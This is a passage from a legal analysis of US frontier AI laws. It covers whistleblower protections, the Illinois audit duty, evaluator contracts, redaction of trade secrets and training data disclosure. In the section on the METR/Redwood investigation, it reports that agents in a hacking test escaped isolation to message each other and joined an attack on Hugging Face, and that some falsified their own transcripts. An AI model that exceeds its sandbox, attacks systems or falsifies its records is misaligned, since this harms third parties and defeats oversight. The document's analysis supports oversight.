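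Another former researcher, Todor Markov, made a similar allegation in an affidavit. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, he said departing staff had to sign strict confidentiality agreements to keep their equity. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first denied knowing about the agreements, but documents with his signature later surfaced. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements.

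In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about employees' right to raise concerns. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that they asked AI companies to stop banning criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and to accept public disclosure if other channels failed. Sayidali and colleagues note that the signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

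Section 1107.1 meets some of these demands. It covers catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. If a developer made a covered employee sign a promise never to criticize it to anyone, the promise would be unlawful insofar as it prevented a protected report to the Attorney General. A developer might argue that a threat to cancel equity doesn't "prevent" a report, because the employee can still report and forfeit the equity. That argument would probably fail, since a threat to take away $2 million would stop most people from reporting.

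Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, though, and section 1107.1 does not protect public warnings. It is also unclear how far the section protects former employees. If someone signs an exit agreement on their last day of work, the developer has "entered into" a contract with an employee, but if they sign a month later, the developer could argue that the section no longer applies.

### The dismissals of October 2026

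On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* identifies them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The researchers and OpenAI give very different accounts of why.

OpenAI wrote on October 9 that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, adds that OpenAI said the three fired employees had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, the company denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns.

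The researchers call these reasons pretexts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak was the technical contact for an investigation by two such organizations, METR and Redwood Research, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing.

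Wang wrote that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. The three add in their joint letter, summarized in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. They also say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

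*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman on October 29 what information the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They wanted answers by November 13. Constantin also relays reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood.

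California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, not over the dismissals. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not section 1107.1. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. If the allegation is true, it shows why regulators need employees to be free to talk to them.

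### How section 1107.1 applies to the dismissals

No court appears to have ruled on the dismissals, and the public facts are not enough to tell whether OpenAI broke the law. But if California employment law covers all three researchers, those facts show which parts of a claim would be easy and which would be difficult.

OpenAI is a frontier developer. Balesni and Korbak were very probably covered employees, since both worked on safety and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. SB 53's definition depends on an employee's responsibility for the *risk* of critical safety incidents, so California's decision that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold does not affect their status. Wang also worked on AI safety, but whether she was covered would depend more on her exact duties.

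**The researchers' conversations with METR and Redwood are the weakest basis for a claim.** Neither organization is a government authority or has authority over OpenAI's employees. Even if OpenAI fired Korbak solely because of how he talked to METR, section 1107.1(a) would not protect those conversations. Section 1102.5 would not normally protect them either. OpenAI's agreement to let METR and Redwood examine its records may help the researchers show that they followed company rules, but it does not make either organization a protected recipient.

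Their internal warnings are more likely to be protected. According to RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026), Korbak says he repeatedly raised concerns about losing the ability to monitor the reasoning of AI agents. If he told his manager, who would be a protected recipient, a court would then consider how specific the warning was. A general statement that the industry might lose an important safety tool might not describe a "specific and substantial danger". A warning that a particular model could evade its monitors and attack a power grid would be much more likely to qualify.

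The researchers would also have to show that protected warnings contributed to the dismissals. They could point to the timing, the lack of written reasons and the fact that all three were known for safety work. OpenAI could answer that many of its employees criticize it openly and keep their jobs.

If the researchers got that far, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Records showing that they sent confidential files to outsiders could be enough. Disappearing messages alone would be weaker evidence, because many people use that setting for ordinary conversations. In Wang's case, a court would want to know how OpenAI treated other employees who kept access to an inbox by mistake. If OpenAI only corrected their permissions, its explanation for firing her would be hard to accept.

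### The case for information controls

Developers have good reasons to restrict what employees share, even with people who mean well. Details of how a model escaped its monitors could help someone make another model do the same. Incident files may contain a customer's secrets or details of an unpatched software vulnerability. An outside organization may have weaker security than the developer, and the developer cannot get information back once it leaves the company.

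SB 53 itself requires some of these controls. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer, including by people inside the company. A developer that let every employee decide what to share with outside researchers would struggle to keep that promise. Legislators also seem to have accepted part of this argument, since section 1107.1 protects reports to a short list of officials and superiors without giving employees a general right to publish.

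Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticizes OpenAI's record in his newsletter thezvi, accepts that legal, ethical and practical considerations could prevent the company from explaining a dismissal even if it acted properly. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that its stated reason for a dismissal is false.

Confidentiality rules still need to be specific, because an employee who does not know which conversations are allowed will tend to avoid all of them, including protected ones. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A written rule could specify which information an employee may share, with whom, on which systems and with whose approval, and it could exempt protected disclosures in plain language. A developer that fires someone for breaking a specific rule it has enforced against others also has a much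 better chance of proving in court that it would have fired them even if they had not made a safety report.

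## Audit access and the contracts that restrict evaluators

Outside evaluators have weaker legal rights than a developer's own safety staff. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code does not protect them, and neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act entitles them to see a developer's records. An earlier version of SB 53 included a yearly audit starting in 2030, but the California Legislature removed it before passing the bill. An evaluator in either state therefore sees only what the developer agrees to show it and can publish only what its contract allows.

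From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to open their records to an independent auditor. The Illinois law is the only US law on frontier models that requires a third-party audit. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only US AI law with such a requirement, but New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring software.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the final text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the audit has five steps:

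1. Each year the developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.
2. The developer gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may impose security rules on the auditor.
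3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and set out the auditor's methods and the nature of the information it reviewed. It must also name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
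4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.
5. The developer keeps an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers the frontier AI framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor does not directly check whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline. The auditor could still ask for incident records, because section 10 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

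The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the audit, so a developer that hires its first auditor in December 2028 might not receive a report, or have to publish one, until well into 2029.

The ban on financial interests will probably cause disputes, because the Act does not define "financial interest." NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first "embedded" evaluation, in which outside staff work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. If Anthropic hired Accenture for the Illinois audit, a critic could argue that Accenture has a financial interest because it profits when Anthropic does well. Accenture could reply that a financial interest *in* a company normally means owning part of it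 or lending it money. Under that reading, the business relationship would not disqualify Accenture, though it would still make some readers doubt the audit report.

A strict reading also has a drawback, because few firms can do this work. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies already.

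### When a security rule becomes a denial of access

The Act lets a developer impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect the developer's trade secrets, confidential business information or cybersecurity, or to protect national security or public safety. The Act's examples are on-site review, confidentiality requirements, and limits on taking notes and on copying, retaining or removing materials.

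These examples all concern how the auditor handles information. None allows the developer to withhold something the auditor reasonably needs, and the sentence before them requires access to "all materials reasonably necessary". A court would try to give effect to both sentences, so it would probably accept a security rule that serves one of the listed purposes and still lets the auditor complete the full audit. The table applies that test to terms a developer might put in the auditor's contract.

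| Term | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor reads test logs on a company computer in a locked room | Lawful | The Act expressly allows on-site review |
| The auditor's notes must stay in the building | Lawful, if the auditor can consult them while writing | The Act allows limits on notes and removal |
| The auditor may take no notes on 40,000 pages of records | Unlawful | Nobody could write the required assessment from memory |
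| The auditor has three days to review a year's records | Probably unlawful | A short visit limits the audit more than it protects any secret |
| A company employee watches the auditor read | Probably lawful | Supervision can prevent copying without hiding anything |
| The developer withholds source code because it is a trade secret | Unlawful, if the auditor reasonably needs the code | The developer may protect the secret during the audit, but not withhold it |
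| The auditor may report a violation only with the developer's consent | Unlawful | The report must describe material deviations |
| The auditor may not discuss the audit with journalists | Lawful | The Act allows confidentiality requirements, and the developer must publish the report anyway |

Most disputes will be about what is "reasonably necessary". Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose biotechnology partner forbids it to reveal test results, has promised in its framework to run a pathogen test before every release. The auditor can see the unredacted transparency report, because the Act names such documents. Whether it can also see the partner's raw results depends on what it is trying to find out. A dated invoice and a signed summary may be enough to show that the test took place. If the auditor suspects that the published summary left out an alarming result, it needs the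 results themselves.

The partner's best argument is therefore that the auditor does not need the data. If that argument fails, the contract forbids something the Act requires, and a court would very probably refuse to enforce it to block the auditor's access. The developer could still require the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the results on site.

The Act grants access to "materials" and does not mention interviews, so a developer might offer documents but forbid its staff to speak to the auditor. That would be risky, because the auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards and assess whether the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance, which seems hard to do without asking them. Employees also have reason to be careful about speaking openly, because section 20 of the Act, which closely follows California's section 1107.1,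 does not list the auditor among the people to whom safety staff may report.

An auditor that cannot get the records it needs has limited remedies. The Act creates no private right to sue, and its penalty section does not list denial of access as a separate violation. The Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the necessary records is not the audit the Act requires. If that argument succeeded, the developer could face the Act's usual fines.

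The audit report gives the auditor more leverage. Section 10 requires the developer to grant access, and the auditor must describe material deviations from that section in the report. If the developer refuses to hand over test logs, the auditor should record the refusal as a deviation, and the developer must then publish that finding.

A developer could try to avoid this by dismissing the auditor before the audit is finished and hiring another. The Act does not forbid the switch or require the developer to disclose it. The first auditor's confidentiality agreement could keep it from telling the public, but under the First Circuit's reasoning in *Astra*, a court would probably not enforce the agreement if the auditor told the Attorney General.

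### What the state can see

Illinois officials receive the redacted report and may request access to it, but the text grants that access only "with redactions". DLA Piper points out that no provision explicitly entitles any state body to an unredacted copy.

The right to request access would be pointless if officials received only the published copy, which they already have. A court might avoid that result by comparing the provisions on publication and requests. The Act allows "appropriate" redactions in the published copy without defining "appropriate", while the provision on requests mentions only redactions that the Act specifically permits, such as those protecting trade secrets. On this reading, officials could request a fuller version than the public gets, but not a complete one.

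The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them. A developer could hand one over voluntarily, or the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit. But the Attorney General may need the redacted passage to know whether there are grounds to sue. A legislature could solve this by letting officials read the complete report at the developer's office, under the security rules that apply to the auditor.

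### Evaluations that no statute requires

Much of what the public knows about dangerous AI behavior comes from evaluators who test models under contracts with developers, and those contracts govern nearly all of the evaluators' work.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said this was still true on October 5. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

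The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets without restricting what evaluators could write in their reports, although the second would reduce the number of available evaluators in a field with few experts.

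Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that when it has worked with an evaluator before, the evaluator controls its own methods, criteria, conclusions and what it publishes. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

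Both replies leave the companies with more control than their public statements suggested. A company with the right to approve a report can also block it, and new evaluators are the least able to object. OpenAI's position is better, but a company that decides what counts as confidential can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place.

Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. The effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential information". The evaluator can still publish its findings if the definition covers only source code and customer data, but the company can veto the whole report if it covers test results.

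Even a veto of this kind does not conflict with any of the frontier AI statutes. The duty to publish a summary falls on the developer, which can do so while the evaluator stays silent. The contract matters more if the summary is misleading, because the evaluator could not safely correct it in public. The evaluator would still have a strong argument that no contract can stop it from telling the Attorney General, and its staff could rely on the federal trade secret immunity for confidential reports.

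Evaluators have tried to set their own minimum terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Several organizations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" under which evaluators answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

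According to NPR, one of these disclosures revealed that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ultimately got four. The standard does not bind OpenAI, so it did not get SecureBio more time, but readers of the evaluation can take the short schedule into account. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), likewise recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's limits and repeat it where feasible.

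### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented voluntary investigation began after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to it on July 29, 2026, and two nonprofits carried it out: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies loss of control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack and the conditions under which three researchers studied it.

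During a test of hacking skills, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. To reconstruct what happened, the researchers needed the messages and the transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, largely because the first sets of data were incomplete.

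| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 285 | The researchers could not draw confident conclusions; the full message records arrived late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The researchers concluded that they had only a minority of the relevant activity; OpenAI's own check put the share at roughly 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The researchers could trace well over 95% of the relevant messages to agents in their data |

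The researchers learned only on their third visit, from the late data, that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The researchers eventually found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. A report based on the first visit alone would have missed one of the most worrying facts about the incident.

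The delay does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything. The company was still investigating the attack itself. After the first visit, the researchers offered to proceed with incomplete data if they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial time to assemble everything they had asked for, but later supplied most of it. Nine of its employees answered the researchers' questions in some depth.

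Other limits came from the agreement and remained in place. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The researchers could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

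The researchers had so much data that they also had to delegate much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for the other 5% of the agents in the attack. They acknowledged that they could not rule out having been misled by it. METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The Illinois Act would probably treat such access as lawful compensation if the auditor used it only for the audit, but free access for the auditor's unrelated research would look more like a financial interest.

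OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company limited the public version to 30 for intellectual property reasons. It also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. According to the statement at the front of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

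OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They write in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

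The admission makes the report more credible because readers know where to be careful. The factual findings deserve considerable trust, since the researchers published them even though OpenAI knew they would embarrass it. The praise for OpenAI's cooperation deserves somewhat less trust. The footnote also shows that better contracts can solve only part of the problem, because an evaluator with full publication rights would still need the developer's permission to come back.

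A compulsory audit would weaken that pressure because the developer could not respond to a critical report by giving up audits, though it could still hire a more agreeable firm the next year. The Illinois Act would also prevent some of the limits that METR accepted. The Act defines the scope of the audit, so a developer could not narrow the audit to seven chosen questions or supply only a third of the relevant records if the auditor reasonably needed the rest.

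But the Illinois audit is a yearly compliance check and does not require an independent investigation after an incident. An auditor could probably ask for records of an attack like this one, but it would be judging whether the company followed its framework, and might never establish why the agents acted as they did.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making investigations compulsory above a certain severity. None of the three state laws requires such investigations.

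### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors for a first round of embedded evaluations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this.

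The terms Apollo has disclosed are better than those METR accepted in the summer. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

A stricter term covers conversations with staff. Apollo may not publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in keeping an employee's mistaken remark from being published as fact. But some of the most useful information, such as a manager's instruction to skip a test, may exist only in people's memories. Employees may also hesitate to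 speak after OpenAI dismissed two researchers who believe their contacts with outside evaluators were the reason.

A developer could not safely copy this term into an Illinois audit contract. If an employee credibly told the auditor that the company had skipped a test its framework required, the auditor would have to describe that deviation whether or not the company attested to it.

The newsletter's author welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged on September 12. OpenAI instead presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies. OpenAI will give assessors some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is a great deal of access, but an assessor with selected resources is less likely than an employee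 to come across a problem that nobody thought to include in the plan.

### How much access an audit needs

Auditors tend to ask for as much access as possible, while developers tend to offer as little as possible. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three audits to test what different kinds of access contribute. The simulations varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a neural network the auditor could use to analyze the results.

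The first audit task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for it and found that more queries and computing power helped more than access to the models' internals. The second task was to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different one. Access to the internals was decisive for this task. The third was to recognize lies by four large language models. Access to a single internal layer brought most of the benefit, while more queries and computing power helped modestly.

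These results suggest that "reasonably necessary" should depend on what the auditor is checking. A developer that refuses to show a model's internals could sometimes make up for it by giving the auditor more queries or computing power. It would have a much weaker case for refusing if the auditor had reason to suspect that it had falsified its published results, because the model's answers alone may not reveal a substitution.

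A court should be cautious about applying the numbers directly. The first two experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and a more skilled auditor might achieve more with the same resources. Much of an Illinois audit will also consist of reading documents and checking procedures, where access to a model's internals makes no difference.

### Terms of service that keep researchers out

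Many researchers never negotiate a contract with the company they study. They use its public product and are bound by its terms of service, which the company writes alone. In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* introduced an open letter that asked AI companies to give legal and technical protection to good-faith research on their models. Researchers had no general legal right to such protection.

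Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives qualified researchers a right of this kind. Large online platforms must let them use publicly accessible data to study risks to society. On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three transparency duties under the Act. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that one breach was that X's terms of service barred researchers from independently collecting public information, for example by scraping (automatically copying web pages). The Commission also found that X's procedure for requesting access created further obstacles for researchers. The other two breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

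X has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court. TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations* reports that the company complained of a superficial investigation, serious procedural errors and a "tortured interpretation" of its obligations. The case was still pending in late September 2026, when the US Justice Department applied to support X and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

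If the decision is upheld, a platform cannot use its terms of service to take away access that the Digital Services Act grants. The Commission acted directly against X's restriction, so no researcher had to break X's terms and wait for a lawsuit to find out whether those terms were enforceable.

AI researchers cannot yet rely on the same argument under the frontier AI statutes. Suppose a university laboratory wants to send a chatbot 100,000 automated prompts to test whether it helps people make weapons, and the developer's terms forbid automated use. No provision of the California, New York or Illinois laws entitles the laboratory to run the test, so the terms do not conflict with those laws and the developer can close the laboratory's account. The Illinois law does create a right of access, but only for an auditor that the developer has hired.

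## Trade secrets and information owed to third parties

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will be able to read a developer's unredacted safety documents, but the public will see only what the developer publishes. All three state laws let a developer remove its own trade secrets from published documents. None of them mentions a supplier's trade secrets, or information that is confidential only because of a contract. A developer that has licensed data or hired a laboratory therefore needs to know whether the information it holds is its own trade secret, a supplier's trade secret, or confidential only by contract.

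Suppose the biotechnology company from the earlier example has invented a way to measure whether a model's instructions would produce a working toxin. Only a few clients know the method, all under confidentiality agreements, and rivals would pay to learn it. The method is probably a trade secret. According to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), information qualifies under both California and federal law if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken steps to keep it secret.

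The contract may cover much more than the method. If it defines everything the partner sends as confidential, it covers even junior staff names and meeting dates, but that does not make them trade secrets. A developer that publishes a meeting date risks only a claim for breach of contract. If it publishes the method, the partner can also sue under trade secret law, which applies even to people who never signed a contract, such as a rival that knowingly buys a stolen copy.

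Test results are harder to classify. A result can be a trade secret if competitors could profit from it, for instance by not repeating a failed experiment. But a finding that the model gave dangerous help is sensitive mainly because it embarrasses the developer, and trade secret law does not protect against embarrassment.

### What a developer may redact

SB 53 allows a redaction only where it is "necessary" for one of the purposes listed earlier, and the enacted text on AGORA words those purposes narrowly. A developer may redact information to protect its own cybersecurity but not a customer's, although an unpatched flaw in a hospital's network would probably qualify under public safety. The national security purpose covers only the United States, so a developer that tested a model with a British agency could not cite British secrecy alone as grounds for a redaction.

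A supplier's trade secret has to come in through the last ground, compliance with "any federal or state law". Martinez (2025), writing for a law review's blog, suggests that a developer could use it this way but warns that nobody knows which justifications will suffice. The argument would run as follows:

1. Federal and California trade secret law forbid a company to disclose a secret that it received under a duty of confidence, unless the owner consents.
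2. The supplier gave the developer its method under such a duty and has not consented.
3. Publishing the method would therefore violate trade secret law.
4. The developer must redact the method to comply with that law.

An opponent could attack the third step as circular. If SB 53 requires publication, California law arguably permits it, and a permitted disclosure is not a violation. This objection works under California's trade secret law but not under the federal statute, because a state cannot authorize what federal law forbids.

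The opponent could also argue that the Legislature protected only "the frontier developer's trade secrets". It could have written this more broadly, as it did when it required officials who pass on incident reports to consider risks to "trade secrets" without mentioning the owner. The developer has a good answer, which is that it needed express permission to redact its own secrets because publishing them breaks no law. Other laws already protect a supplier's secrets, and the last ground preserves that protection. A court would probably let a developer withhold a supplier's genuine trade secret.

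The same argument fails for information that only a contract protects. A court would very probably refuse to enforce a promise not to publish what SB 53 requires, so the developer would have no contractual duty to redact it. And if a partner could require redaction on the ground that contract law is state law, any two companies could hide a test result by agreeing to keep it confidential.

| Information | May the developer redact it? | Reason |
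|---|---|---|
| Developer's own unpublished testing method | Yes, if it is a trade secret | Express ground |
| Steps for making a pathogen | Yes | Public safety |
| Supplier's toxin measurement method | Probably | Trade secret law forbids disclosure without consent |
| Medical details of a test volunteer | Yes, if a privacy law forbids disclosure | Compliance with other law |
| Finding that the model gave dangerous help | Very probably not | A contract alone is no ground |
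| Partner's name, confidential only by contract | No, but the developer can usually leave it out | The Act does not require the name |

The last row matters most in practice. The Act requires only summaries, so a developer that leaves out the partner's name and the details of its method has nothing to redact.

Careful drafting also helps with documents that go only to the state. Martinez observes that a developer's quarterly filings, which the redaction clause does not cover, are based on internal-use assessments that may contain a supplier's data. But the state asks for a summary of each assessment, and a developer can usually describe a risk without reproducing the data. The developer should not count on the federal trade secret immunity described earlier, because a routine filing does not report a suspected violation of law.

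### Describing redactions and keeping the full text

A note reading "confidential material removed" would probably not satisfy the duty to describe a redaction's character and justification, since it gives neither. The developer would do better to write that the two removed paragraphs describe an outside company's method for measuring toxins, and that federal trade secret law forbids publishing them. This note would satisfy most contracts because it does not name the company. If a contract requires the developer to keep secret that outside testing took place, the developer cannot comply with that term however it words the note, because it must disclose in its transparency report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

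The duty to keep the unredacted text for five years can conflict with confidentiality agreements, many of which require the recipient to return or destroy everything within, say, 30 days of the contract's end. If the developer redacted the partner's method from its report, it has to keep the original passage for years after that date. Some agreements make an exception for copies that the law requires. Without one, the statute should prevail for the redacted passage, but the developer would still have to return or destroy the rest of the partner's files. It could avoid the conflict by leaving the method out of the original document, since it would then have no redacted passage to keep.

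New York's redaction rules match California's. The New York State Legislature's text also allows penalties against a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, which would include a developer that redacts its report excessively.

The Illinois redaction clause is nearly identical, but the rest of the Act makes the omission of contractual secrets clearer. The Act's audit provisions let developers impose security rules to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information", but of these two categories, its grounds for redacting published documents include only trade secrets. A court would probably infer that legislators deliberately chose not to let other confidential business information justify a redaction. The clause also refers to "State law" with a capital S, which the Act normally uses for Illinois, so a developer there might be unable to rely on California's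 trade secret law. It could still cite the federal statute.

In all three states, the developer decides what to redact without needing an official's approval in advance. California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to compare the redacted version with the full text. The Attorney General could demand the full text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect that the developer had redacted too much.

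### Licensed training data

Developers often license data from publishers, photo agencies and specialist databases, and the licence may forbid them to reveal its terms. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish "a high-level summary" of their training datasets. It took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. It applies to companies of any size and, unlike SB 53, has no redaction clause.

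The summary must address twelve topics, including the datasets' "sources or owners", whether the developer bought or licensed them, the types of data, and the number of data points, which the developer may give as a range (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce the law through the Unfair Competition Law, and that California's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

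The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers state whether they have commercial licences with rightsholders and what kinds of content the licences cover, but they do not have to name the rightsholders.

Suppose a developer pays a newspaper publisher $20 million for its archive, and the licence forbids both sides to disclose anything about the deal.

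| Fact the licence keeps secret | California's AB 2013 | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| That the developer licensed any data | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| That the data consists of text | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| Publisher's name | Unclear | Need not disclose |
| Price and length of the licence | Need not disclose | Need not disclose |

The developer can satisfy the EU and keep most of its promise. In California, the dispute would be over whether it must name the publisher. AB 2013 asks for "sources *or* owners", so the developer could argue that it may describe the source as "licensed newspaper archives" and leave out the owner. The words "high-level summary" support this reading, and OpenAI's published summary uses broad categories such as data from partnerships. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, read AB 2013 as covering information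 about whom a dataset came from. They list vendors and contracts as further kinds of disclosure, without linking either to an existing law.

The developer's reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it. The developer may face an enforcement action if it leaves out the name and the state's lawyers take the stricter view. If it discloses the name to be safe, the publisher can argue that the law never required disclosure and so that the contract's compelled-disclosure exception does not apply.

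A secrecy clause can also hide a false summary. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely check these disclosures by testing the finished model, and that complaints may have to come from people who know the truth, such as data vendors. If a developer falsely denies licensing any news, the publisher that licensed news to it may be bound by that licence to keep quiet. The reasoning in *Astra* would give the publisher a strong argument that it could still tell the Attorney General, but not necessarily that it could tell the press.

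### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

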